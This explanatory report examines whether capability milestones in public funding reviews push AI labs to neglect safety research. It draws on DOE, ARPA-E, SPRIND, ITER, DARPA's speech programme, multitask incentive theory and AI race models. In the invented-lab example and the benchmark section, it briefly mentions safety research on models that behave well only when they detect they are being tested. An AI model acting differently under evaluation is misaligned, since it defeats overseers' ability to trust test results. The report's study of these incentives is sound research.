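# Whether capability milestones in funding reviews push publicly funded AI labs to deprioritize safety

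## Funding gates, milestones and what counts as safety

Public research agencies often pay for long projects in phases. At the end of each phase, the agency reviews what the project has achieved and decides whether to continue, change or end it. This scheduled review is called a funding gate. Agencies use gates because nobody knows at the outset whether a risky project will work, and a gate limits how much public money is lost if it fails. The practice is spreading. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced $1.5 billion over ten years for independent research teams whose funding will depend on milestones.

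Many funding gates for AI labs are based on capability, meaning what a system can do, as shown by a test or demonstration. These labs also do safety research, which is work on making AI systems act as intended and checking whether they do. The worry is that a lab might neglect safety research if its survival depends on capability.

Suppose a government founds an AI lab with forty researchers and gives it 18 months to reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance. If the lab misses the score, it closes. Ten of the researchers do safety research, studying whether the lab's model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. In month 14 the score is still too low. The director can move the ten to work on the benchmark, or leave them where they are and risk all forty jobs. The pressure to move them comes from what the agency measures and when, even though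 the funding agreement doesn't forbid safety research and perhaps nobody at the agency wants less of it.

### How a phased award works

Before work starts on a project funded by the US Department of Energy, the department and the recipient agree on a plan. The department's template for that plan, *Statement of Project Objectives* (2026), divides a project into budget periods of roughly 12 to 18 months, with a decision on further funding at the end of each. Within each period, the recipient works towards milestones, which are dated markers of progress. Every project needs at least one milestone per quarter, and at least one a year must be a measurable technical achievement rather than just a finished task. The recipient must say in advance how each milestone will be verified.

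The agency monitors projects between gates and can adjust their milestones. At ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy technology, project teams report to a programme director every quarter. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a missed milestone does not by itself end a project. The director tries to find out why the team missed it, and the two sides may then agree to lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones too easily, the director may make the later ones harder. Because the plan stays negotiable throughout, a safety milestone could be added or dropped partway through a project. However, the National Academies note that the law requires directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

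The Department of Energy's *Special Terms and Conditions* (2026) requires a recipient to apply for the next budget period at least 90 days before the current one ends, so a team funded for 18 months has about 15 months to produce the results it will report. At this gate, the department reviews the team's technical progress against the agreed plan, its compliance with the award's terms, security risks, and whether Congress has provided the money. It may then continue the project, redirect it or stop funding it, and if it stops, it owes nothing beyond the funds for the current period. The security check means that a gate can already include a condition unrelated to performance.

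This way of managing projects draws heavily on product development in industry. Robert Cooper, a Canadian management scholar, watched teams bring new products to market and turned what the successful ones did into a sequence of work stages separated by gates. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* dates the term "Stage-Gate" to 1988 and gives the usual outcomes of a gate as go, kill, hold or recycle. *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (Cooper, 1994) presents such systems as successors to a NASA-based process of the 1960s.

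The model fitted fundamental research badly. In Five is' *Stage-Gate* (2013), an interview with the consulting firm, Cooper recalled a researcher who said the process was killing his project because it required a business case for a substance with no known use yet. Cooper's answer was a separate version for technology development. A good deal of AI safety research seems closer to that researcher's project than to developing a telephone system, whose use is known from the start.

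### Targets, rankings and vetoes

An ordinary milestone records progress. A go/no-go milestone is a target that a project must meet at a gate to keep its funding. In one of the worked examples in the Department of Energy template, a company is developing a coating for glass panels and a machine to apply it. Proving that the machine's safety interlocks work is an ordinary milestone, and a video is enough proof. The company's funding depends instead on go/no-go milestones for performance, production and sales. By month 12, it must make a 100-litre batch of coating that improves performance by more than 2 percentage points. By month 30, the machine must coat large panels at 50 an hour with a 2.5-point improvement and few defects, and by month 36 the company must have sold and installed one machine. A national laboratory tests samples for the first two of these milestones.

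A team running late could use such a table to see which work can wait. The example is only a drafting aid, though, and the sale probably still requires safety work, because the company signs off the safety systems two months earlier and few customers would accept a machine without them. An AI lab at a benchmark gate has no customer to insist on safety in this way.

A down-select is a gate at which the funder ranks competing teams and continues only some of them. Under Department of Energy terms, an ordinary continuation application is non-competitive, while a down-select application competes with others for the next phase. A team facing a fixed target can reach it and then turn to other work, including safety. In a down-select, a team may meet every agreed target and still lose its funding because others did better, so it always has a reason to pursue more capability.

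Germany is now running a competition that narrows a field of publicly funded AI labs in stages. SPRIND (2026), the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, announced in July the ten teams in its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. Each receives up to €3 million for the first stage, which ends in February 2027. Up to six will then receive another €8 million each, and up to three of those will receive a further €15.5 million. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a set of slides from a webinar for applicants, lists the jury's options at each gate as "go", "pivot" and "stop". The first-stage milestones include early technical proof of the team's central idea and models or code that show a new way to scale. The jury judges the approach, the work plan, the team and the economic prospects.

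Safety is not among those milestones or the four criteria, but the slides refer applicants to the official call and the contracts for the final conditions. ResearchConnect's *SPRIND Challenge*, a summary on a funding database, includes "controllable, auditable" systems among the challenge's focus points and mentions safety among the things teams should document for investors. So safety is one of the programme's aims, but no gate has taken place yet, and it is unclear whether safety will count when the jury cuts ten teams to six.

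A hold point, by contrast, is a point past which work may not proceed until a safety authority agrees. In Canada, hold points are conditions of a reactor's licence, and only the nuclear regulator's commission or an officer it designates can lift them (CNSC, *Regulatory hold points*). ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has had one since 2013. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) explains that ITER may not weld the first two sections of its vacuum vessel together, a step that engineers regard as irreversible, until it has satisfied the French nuclear regulator on two matters. These are the strength of the concrete slab under the building as built and the maps that predict radiation levels wherever people will be. In January 2022 the regulator declined to lift the hold point on the planned date and asked for more analysis.

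The regulator does not fund ITER and has no stake in how well the reactor performs. It can stop work such as a weld but cannot cancel the budget. A funder at a gate has the opposite powers, and it usually judges safety, if at all, together with everything else it wants from the project.

### What "safety" means in different projects

For an AI lab, safety mostly means alignment and assurance. Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Assurance is evidence, such as a proof or a measured failure rate, that a system stays within stated limits. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a proposal for a European public AI lab, gives examples of research in this area: tools for mapping what happens inside a neural network, and network designs with mathematical guarantees on their outputs.

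Safety activities also include work on more reliable reasoning, which would make models fabricate less often. This would raise scores on many benchmarks too, so a capability gate would reward it. A gate most threatens research that takes time and adds nothing to the score, such as a search for rare conditions under which a model misbehaves. Anyone counting a lab's safety staff before and after a review has to decide beforehand which of these activities count as safety. Otherwise, a lab could appear to protect safety by relabelling its capability work.

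At ITER and in the case of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 with seven astronauts aboard, "safety" means physical safety. The French regulator, now called ASNR, lists the concerns at ITER as large quantities of tritium, intense neutron radiation and the resulting radioactive waste. In the European Union's flagship programmes on the human brain and on graphene, it instead means research on the ethics of a technology or its effects on health.

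The physical cases can show how people in a publicly funded organisation act when a safety question threatens a deadline that matters to their funders. Their behaviour depends on schedules and authority, which AI labs also have. But an AI lab may lose more safety work than these organisations did, or less. Engineers know how to calculate whether a slab will bear its load, while Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the scientific foundations of trustworthy general-purpose AI are still missing. A reviewer who wants proof of safety therefore often has no agreed test to request. A weak slab also endangers the reactor itself, whereas an AI model can pass its benchmark even if the alignment research hasn't been done.

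Ethics and health research is closer to alignment in that respect, because a graphene device will work in a demonstration whether or not anyone has studied what the material does to lungs. But a project manager cannot easily reassign a toxicologist to device physics. Alignment researchers are far easier to move to capability work because they have much the same skills as capability researchers and use the same computers. So if ethics research survived a funding gate, that would only weakly suggest that alignment research would too.

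### What would count as evidence

Criteria that leave out safety give a lab a reason to neglect it, and economists have formally modelled why people put effort into what is rewarded. Neither the incentive nor the model shows that any lab has neglected safety. Petropoulos and colleagues want to reserve at least 25% of their proposed lab's computing and staff spending for foundational research, because they think resources might otherwise shift towards work that produces quick results. The lab does not exist, so their concern is a prediction rather than an observation.

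Showing that a gate displaced safety work requires evidence that a lab took staff, budget, computing time or planned tests away from safety in the months before a review. A record of the reason would make the case much stronger. In the invented lab, the evidence would be ten researchers changing projects in month 14 and a memo in which the director mentions the score. If the lab passed its review and the ten returned to their old work in month 19, the episode would be hard to explain without the gate.

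Real programmes seldom leave clear evidence of cause. When the National Academies studied ARPA-E, they found correlations between changes to a project's milestones and its quarterly ratings. They wrote that establishing cause would require the agency to record exactly why each milestone changed. It would also require a control group, which is extremely difficult to create for a government programme. The same holds for safety research, where most of the available evidence will be documents and dates.

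Before-and-after comparisons also miss displacement that happens at the proposal stage. Applicants read the criteria before they write their proposals, so a team that expects a capability gate may never plan any safety research that could later be cut. Detecting this would require comparing proposals written under different criteria.

Even a visible shift away from safety may have causes other than milestones, such as the funder's mission. SPRIND wants labs that can compete with the United States and China, and it might have chosen the same teams and received much the same research if it had paid all the money upfront. If the mission is the cause, safety's share of the work should be low from the start and change little as a review approaches.

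Competition from private labs could also explain shifts away from safety. SPRIND's challenge page, *Next Frontier AI*, cites the billions that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek invest. The agency's announcement of the ten teams mentions three European start-ups that recently raised between $650 million and $1.1 billion each. A team in the challenge can receive at most €26.5 million of public money. A lab in that position may start racing, which means speeding up capability work and compromising safety to stay ahead of competitors. If competition is the cause, the shifts should follow rivals' releases and funding rounds more closely than review dates, and they should also occur at labs without funding gates. Competition and funding gates can also act together, since SPRIND encourages its teams to seek private investors during the challenge and will help the winners raise a billion euros each.

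Finally, researchers may prefer to build things. Someone who founds a lab to invent a new kind of AI may have little interest in testing its failures, whether or not the lab faces a funding gate. If so, teams under identical criteria would do very different amounts of safety work, depending on who runs them.

Of these rival explanations, the funder's mission is the hardest to separate from the funding gate, because the funder naturally writes the gate's criteria to suit its mission. A gate in a programme whose declared purpose is safety would help to distinguish the two, and the British government's Safeguarded AI programme has one.

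## Why a capability gate might crowd out safety work

Crowding out is the loss of effort on unrewarded work that follows when a funder rewards other work. For a capability gate to crowd out safety research at an AI lab, four things have to be true:

1. The lab's survival depends on passing the gate.
2. The gate measures capability and not safety.
3. Safety research uses the same staff and computers as capability work.
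4. Safety research does not itself help the lab pass.

If any of these conditions is false, much of the pressure goes away. A director with other income depends less on meeting the target. If the gate also tests safety, the director needs safety researchers to pass. If those researchers can't do capability work, moving them to it would not help, and if their safety work raises the score, cutting it would lower the lab's chance of passing. In practice, each condition is usually true to some degree.

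### How much depends on the gate

A capability gate can be less final than the funding agreement suggests. ARPA-E's milestones, for example, are negotiable. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment, describes a culture with a high tolerance for failure, although the agency does end some projects early. A lab that expects such treatment has less reason to take resources from its safety team. But its director has to decide before knowing how strict the review will be. A director who fears a strict review might cancel safety experiments in month 14, and a lenient review in month 18 would not restore them.

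Some researchers take the risk. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway, knowing that the funding would end without strong data in time. The data arrived, the NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Scientists who took the same risk and failed are harder to find, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), who tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, say that it might be atypical.

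A lab with private money also has less at stake in a public review, but that money may not help safety research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is and may choose on features and performance instead. Investors may therefore want much the same capability gains that the public funder's benchmark rewards.

### What the gate measures

High stakes do not have to harm safety. Drug companies compete hard to be first to market, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive safety testing before approval. Doctors and patients also prefer drugs with a proven record. When a gate tests safety, even a company under intense pressure to pass has to do the safety work.

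*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. At set checkpoints, the team would have to present a safety case, a positive argument that the next stage is safe, before continuing. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. No government has tested the proposal, and it assumes that reviewers can tell a good safety case from a bad one, which is harder to do for AI than for drugs.

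### Shared staff and computers

Several writers on AI races assume that safety and capability compete for the same resources. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up by investing in safety testing.

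A lab whose resources grow can do more of both capability and safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each developer then has enough resources to pursue both.

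A lab with years to plan can hire more researchers. In the last few months before a review, it can rarely hire and train them in time, so it has to rely on existing staff to raise its score. Capability and safety work are therefore likely to compete most for staff just before the gate. A funder could reduce this competition with a ring-fenced budget, a share of the money that the lab may spend only on a named purpose.

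### Safety work that helps a lab pass

The weakest of the four conditions is that safety research does not raise the score. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, includes this objection to an early model of AI races: developers need at least some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. The clearest example is work on reliable reasoning, which also raises benchmark scores.

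How much a capability gate would crowd out safety work depends on the test. If the funder watches a robot work for a month in a crowded warehouse, the team has to make it reliable around people. A team needs much less reliability to pass a benchmark of fixed questions. Neither test would reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, so research on that problem wouldn't help a team pass either one.

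### Paying for one task out of several

The standard economic account of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

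In their model, an employer cannot observe a worker's effort directly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a commission on whatever it can measure. In the main version, the worker can divide attention among tasks in any way and cares only about the total, because only the total is tiring. The worker therefore spends each additional hour wherever it earns the most. If one task pays a commission and the employer can't measure the other, the worker drops the unmeasured task entirely.

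An employer who values both tasks should respond by paying a smaller commission. With basic skills as task 1 and higher-order thinking as task 2, the best commission rate on test scores, when the teacher does some of both, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more teaching of each kind. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other for the teacher, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure the same effect within each task. r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the test. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the best commission shrinks as higher-order thinking becomes more valuable, and can fall below zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a higher commission on test scores encourages both. This second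 case applies when safety research helps an AI lab pass its gate.

Their starkest result concerns home repairs. An owner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but can't write a contract for courtesy and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without such care, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

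For an AI lab, the equivalent of a fixed wage is funding that doesn't depend on a score, but a funder that offers it loses the protection that gates give to public money. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose that an employer give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A funder could do the same by paying for a safety team whose jobs don't depend on the benchmark.

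The cited evidence comes mostly from sales and fast food. For instance, makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This suggests that managers choose contracts roughly as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence of how researchers behave. A gate also differs from a commission because it pays all or nothing. A lab that is certain to pass or fail gains little by moving its safety researchers to capability work, while a lab near the threshold may gain a great deal.

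### A lab with 100 staff

An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real lab.

The lab has 100 staff, of whom c work on capability and the rest on safety. Its chance of passing the gate is √c/10, so each extra capability researcher helps a little less than the one before. The lab's survival is worth V to the director. Each person on safety is worth 0.3125 in the same units, whether or not the lab passes. The director chooses c to make this total as large as possible:

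V√c/10 + 0.3125(100 − c).

Adding one more capability researcher raises the first part by about V/(20√c) and lowers the second by 0.3125. Setting these equal gives c = (V/6.25)², capped at 100.

| Value of survival (V) | Staff on capability | Staff on safety | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 36 | 80% |
| 60 | about 92 | about 8 | 96% |
| 62.5 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A 25% rise in the value of survival leads the director to assign no one to safety, even though the director cares about safety research as much as before. The shift is this complete partly because the example gives every safety researcher the same value. If the first few were worth more than the rest, as seems likely, the director would keep some of them on safety.

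Now suppose the gate also has a threshold criterion, which the lab must meet whatever its other scores. The criterion requires 25 people's worth of verified safety work. At V = 62.5 the director keeps 25 people on safety, and the chance of passing falls from 100% to about 87%. At V = 50 the criterion changes nothing, because 36 people were already doing safety work. So the threshold matters only for labs under heavy pressure, where it raises the risk that a lab the funder wanted to keep will fail. The funder could avoid that added risk by lowering the capability target.

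The result depends heavily on whether safety work also helps the lab pass the test. Suppose the two kinds of work overlap modestly, with each safety researcher adding a fifth as much to the lab's chances as a capability researcher, so that the chance of passing becomes √(c + 0.2(100 − c))/10. At V = 62.5, and with no threshold, the director now keeps 45 people on safety instead of none. But a director who can choose among safety projects will keep those that raise the score and cut the others, so the number of safety staff could stay high even as the search for hidden failures stops.

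### Short reviews and uncertain research

The workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model already know how to do their tasks, but researchers often have to find out which methods work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can do one of three things in each of two periods: use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is initially less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but if it works in the first period, it becomes the better choice for the second. If it fails, the worker can return to the conventional method.

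Ending a project's funding after one failure can make a conventional method more attractive than a new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conventional method works 50% of the time and the new method 43%, but a new method that has worked once will work again 70% of the time. If researchers can switch to the conventional method after a failure, they can expect about 1.02 successes over two periods by starting with the new method, against 1.00 by using the conventional method throughout. If one failure closes the project, the figures fall to 0.73 for the new method and 0.75 for the conventional one.

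In Manso's model, the contract that best encourages exploration tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays well for later success. It also requires a long-term commitment. A series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't induce exploration at all. Termination isn't always harmful in the model, because the threat of it also stops people from shirking. It does the most damage when the new method takes much more effort than the old one.

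Manso and a colleague tested the idea in a laboratory game in which people ran a lemonade stand and could look for a better place to sell. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of players whose contract tolerated early failure ended with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for performance.

Much alignment research is exploration in this sense, since nobody knows which methods will work on more capable systems. The search for a new kind of AI is also exploration, so a strict early review would discourage both. Standard safety tests, however, use known methods, and a team can finish them on schedule. Manso's theory therefore predicts that gates push labs from speculative research towards dependable results, which may or may not shift them from safety towards capability.

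The best field evidence for this effect comes from biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit funder, with scientists who depended mainly on the NIH. HHMI typically appoints people for five years, reviews them gently the first time and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew them, it pays for two more years while they look for other funding, which makes V smaller in the staffing example. The usual NIH grant pays for a specified project over three to five years, and reviewers are much less forgiving at renewal.

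Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They removed people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, and compared how each group's output changed.

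An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. They took up newer topics, and their later papers shared fewer keywords with their earlier ones. For three years after appointment, they produced highly cited papers at about the same rate as the comparison group, so a funder that reviewed them at 18 months would have seen no benefit. They pulled ahead only after four or five years.

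HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded group. The comparison can't separate the effect of longer funding from that of freedom or better feedback. Still, it is good evidence that the timing and severity of reviews affect what scientists attempt. It doesn't address whether researchers under pressure would drop safety in particular.

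### Racing against other labs

The director in the staffing example had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much it minds losing.

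Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning over losing at s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at se/μ = 1/n. The equilibrium safety level is therefore s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

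With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams. If the two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If the two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

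This model assumes that there is a single winner, that safety subtracts directly from a team's score, and that teams never revise the safety level they choose. Later models change one or more of these assumptions, which changes some of the conclusions.

The finding about information is the least robust. *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive, meaning a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains that information can raise or lower the danger, because rivals who learn they are close have more reason to cut corners, while those who learn they are far apart can relax.

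*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is slight, both firms race. If it is severe, a race is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead will pause to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Openness helps because a firm that can hide its newest systems can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams couldn't use what they learned to hold each other to a slower pace.

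Economists also disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would deter developers from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that they race however large the disaster would be, because all of them would suffer it whoever caused it. Firms may even move too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although the prospect of being first can also tempt them to release a system early.

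The number of competitors matters in most of these models. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly because private rivals respond by being more careful. If so, a government that puts its own lab through a capability gate may lose some of the benefit of having a public lab.

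In several of these models, developers keep some precautions because they fear causing a disaster. That fear restrains a lab director less under a funding gate, because dropping safety research to pass a benchmark causes no disaster at the review. Any harm comes later, perhaps after other people have used the system.

### Fixed targets and down-selects

A down-select is more like a race than a gate with a fixed target is. Suppose two labs each have 70 people on capability and 30 on safety, and both can reach the funder's target with that split. Under a fixed target, both pass and neither needs to change anything. Under a down-select, the funder keeps only the better lab, so each has an even chance. Either lab can improve its odds by moving five people from safety to capability, and the other can restore the balance by doing the same. Their chances are then even again, with ten fewer people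 on safety across the two labs, and nothing prevents them from repeating the process.

A fixed target can still be harsher than a down-select if the funder sets it too high, since every lab could then fail. In a down-select at least one lab survives, and a lab with a commanding lead can keep its safety team. Rivalry also makes a shared safety requirement easier to meet, because if both labs must keep 30 people on safety, neither loses ground to the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the part of a developer's haste that comes from the contest from the part that comes from impatience for the reward. Replacing a down-select with a fixed target would remove only the part that comes from the contest.

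Tournament experiments give some support to the idea that ranking encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite earlier studies in which people often took bigger risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize. The same would apply to a team near the cut-off in a down-select, though the effect varies with the tournament's rules and participants.

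Their own experiment put pairs of people in a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. As in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), only the player who chose unsafe development bore the risk. Each unsafe choice increased that player's chance of a setback if they won or drew, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

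Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. Players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, a link between race position and unsafe choices, which was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The players were also individuals in a short game, with no colleagues to reassign or funder to persuade.

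Neither this experiment nor the HHMI comparison measured safety work at a public AI lab before and after a funding gate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, citing concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. These complaints arose at private labs without such a gate, which fits the rival explanation that commercial competition alone can displace safety work.

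## DARPA: from accuracy targets to assurance targets

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) develops high-risk technology for the US military and has funded AI research since the early 1960s. For most of that time it judged AI projects by what their systems could do. In 2026 it opened two programmes, CLARA and CyPhER Forge, in which teams must also meet targets for assurance, and a third, AI Forge, for research on making AI secure and reliable. The older programmes show how researchers respond to capability targets, and the newer ones show how a funder can set the same kind of target for assurance.

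### How DARPA defines success

George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left behind a list of questions that the agency still puts to people who propose research. The current version has eight:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
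4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final exams will show whether it has worked?

The answer to the eighth question becomes a programme's metrics. None of the questions mentions safety. A team could raise it under risks, but DARPA often uses "risks" to mean things that might make a project fail. In *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), the call for proposals for one of the new programmes, DARPA asks teams to identify "technical and programmatic risks". Applicants don't always have to answer all eight questions. CLARA's optional one-page summary, submitted before a full proposal, covered only three, according to *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

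A programme manager turns the answers into a programme with phases and a numerical target for each phase. DARPA commits to the first phase and usually treats later ones as options, so it can drop a team by not taking up the next option. The manager also sees much more than the final scores. In CyPhER Forge, teams will report at quarterly reviews, and the manager will visit each team at least once per phase. Managers can therefore use their judgement, and at DARPA they have kept some teams that fell short and ended some work that met its goals.

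DARPA set few targets in its first decade of funding AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Leading researchers felt free to ignore immediate applications. After Congress restricted the military in 1969 to research with a direct and apparent military use, DARPA began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. It moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission after critical reviews of AI in Britain and the United States in the 1970s, although at least one leading researcher denied that the British review had any effect in America.

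Robotics researchers lost that money because DARPA changed which fields it supported, not because they failed a milestone. A funder's mission can therefore displace research even without a milestone review.

### A thousand words of speech

The first large test of AI research under a capability target began in 1971. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 words of English spoken by anyone. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against such a project. Roberts went ahead, but the office's advisers cut the goal to a 1,000-word vocabulary on a single narrow subject, with a limited group of speakers and little background noise. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

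The advisers' specification was unusually precise for AI research at the time. According to Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It also had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Reddy led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University, which built the system that came closest to the specification.

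That system, Harpy, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and answered requests to retrieve documents. It misunderstood 5% of sentences and ran about ten times faster than the specification required. Its performance came mainly from a network the researchers built in advance, which held every sentence the grammar allowed and the ways a speaker might pronounce it. To recognise a sentence, Harpy compared paths through the network with the sounds it had received. At each step it kept the best path and a few that matched almost as well and discarded the rest, a method called beam search.

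Harpy therefore never had to make sense of a sentence outside its grammar. The specification allowed this, since it required a "task-oriented grammar". Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, attempted more because it was meant to handle speech that did not fit a predefined set of sentences, but Harpy came closer to the target. In tests on about 100 recorded sentences, Hearsay-II misunderstood 16% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. It also ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

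The more ambitious work still continued. Reddy describes Hearsay-II as the group's major research effort over the last three years of the programme. The group followed several approaches at once and built throwaway systems that deliberately ignored parts of the problem, so it could develop one system for the test and use another to explore. It could do this for five years without knowing which system would succeed. A lab with 18 months might have had to choose earlier.

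The group left the use of probabilities out of Harpy, though the idea later proved valuable. It came from James Baker's Dragon system, which the group first demonstrated in 1974. Dragon treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each with a certain probability of leading to the next. It was more accurate than the group's first system but slower, because it searched every path. Harpy kept Dragon's network without the probabilities. Baker and Janet Baker, a fellow speech researcher, took their statistical approach to IBM in 1975. They later founded Dragon Systems, whose product led the market for speech recognition software by the late 1990s. The speed target may have influenced Harpy's design, but Reddy's stated reason is technical: the search method was faster and more accurate.

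DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without funding the planned second half, despite Harpy's success. The agency and its teams had never settled the details of the final tests, and they disagreed about how to read the results. According to the National Research Council, some DARPA managers believed the programme had failed. J.C.R. Licklider, who had sat on the advisory board, later said the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Others took the decision to end the programme as a warning against imposing short-term milestones on an immature field.

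Licklider's explanation suggests that an AI lab could reach the agreed score at a gate and still lose its funding because reviewers also wanted an impressive demonstration. The lab's director therefore has a reason to keep pushing capability after the lab has reached its target. Vague criteria can thus put more pressure on safety research than a demanding but clear target.

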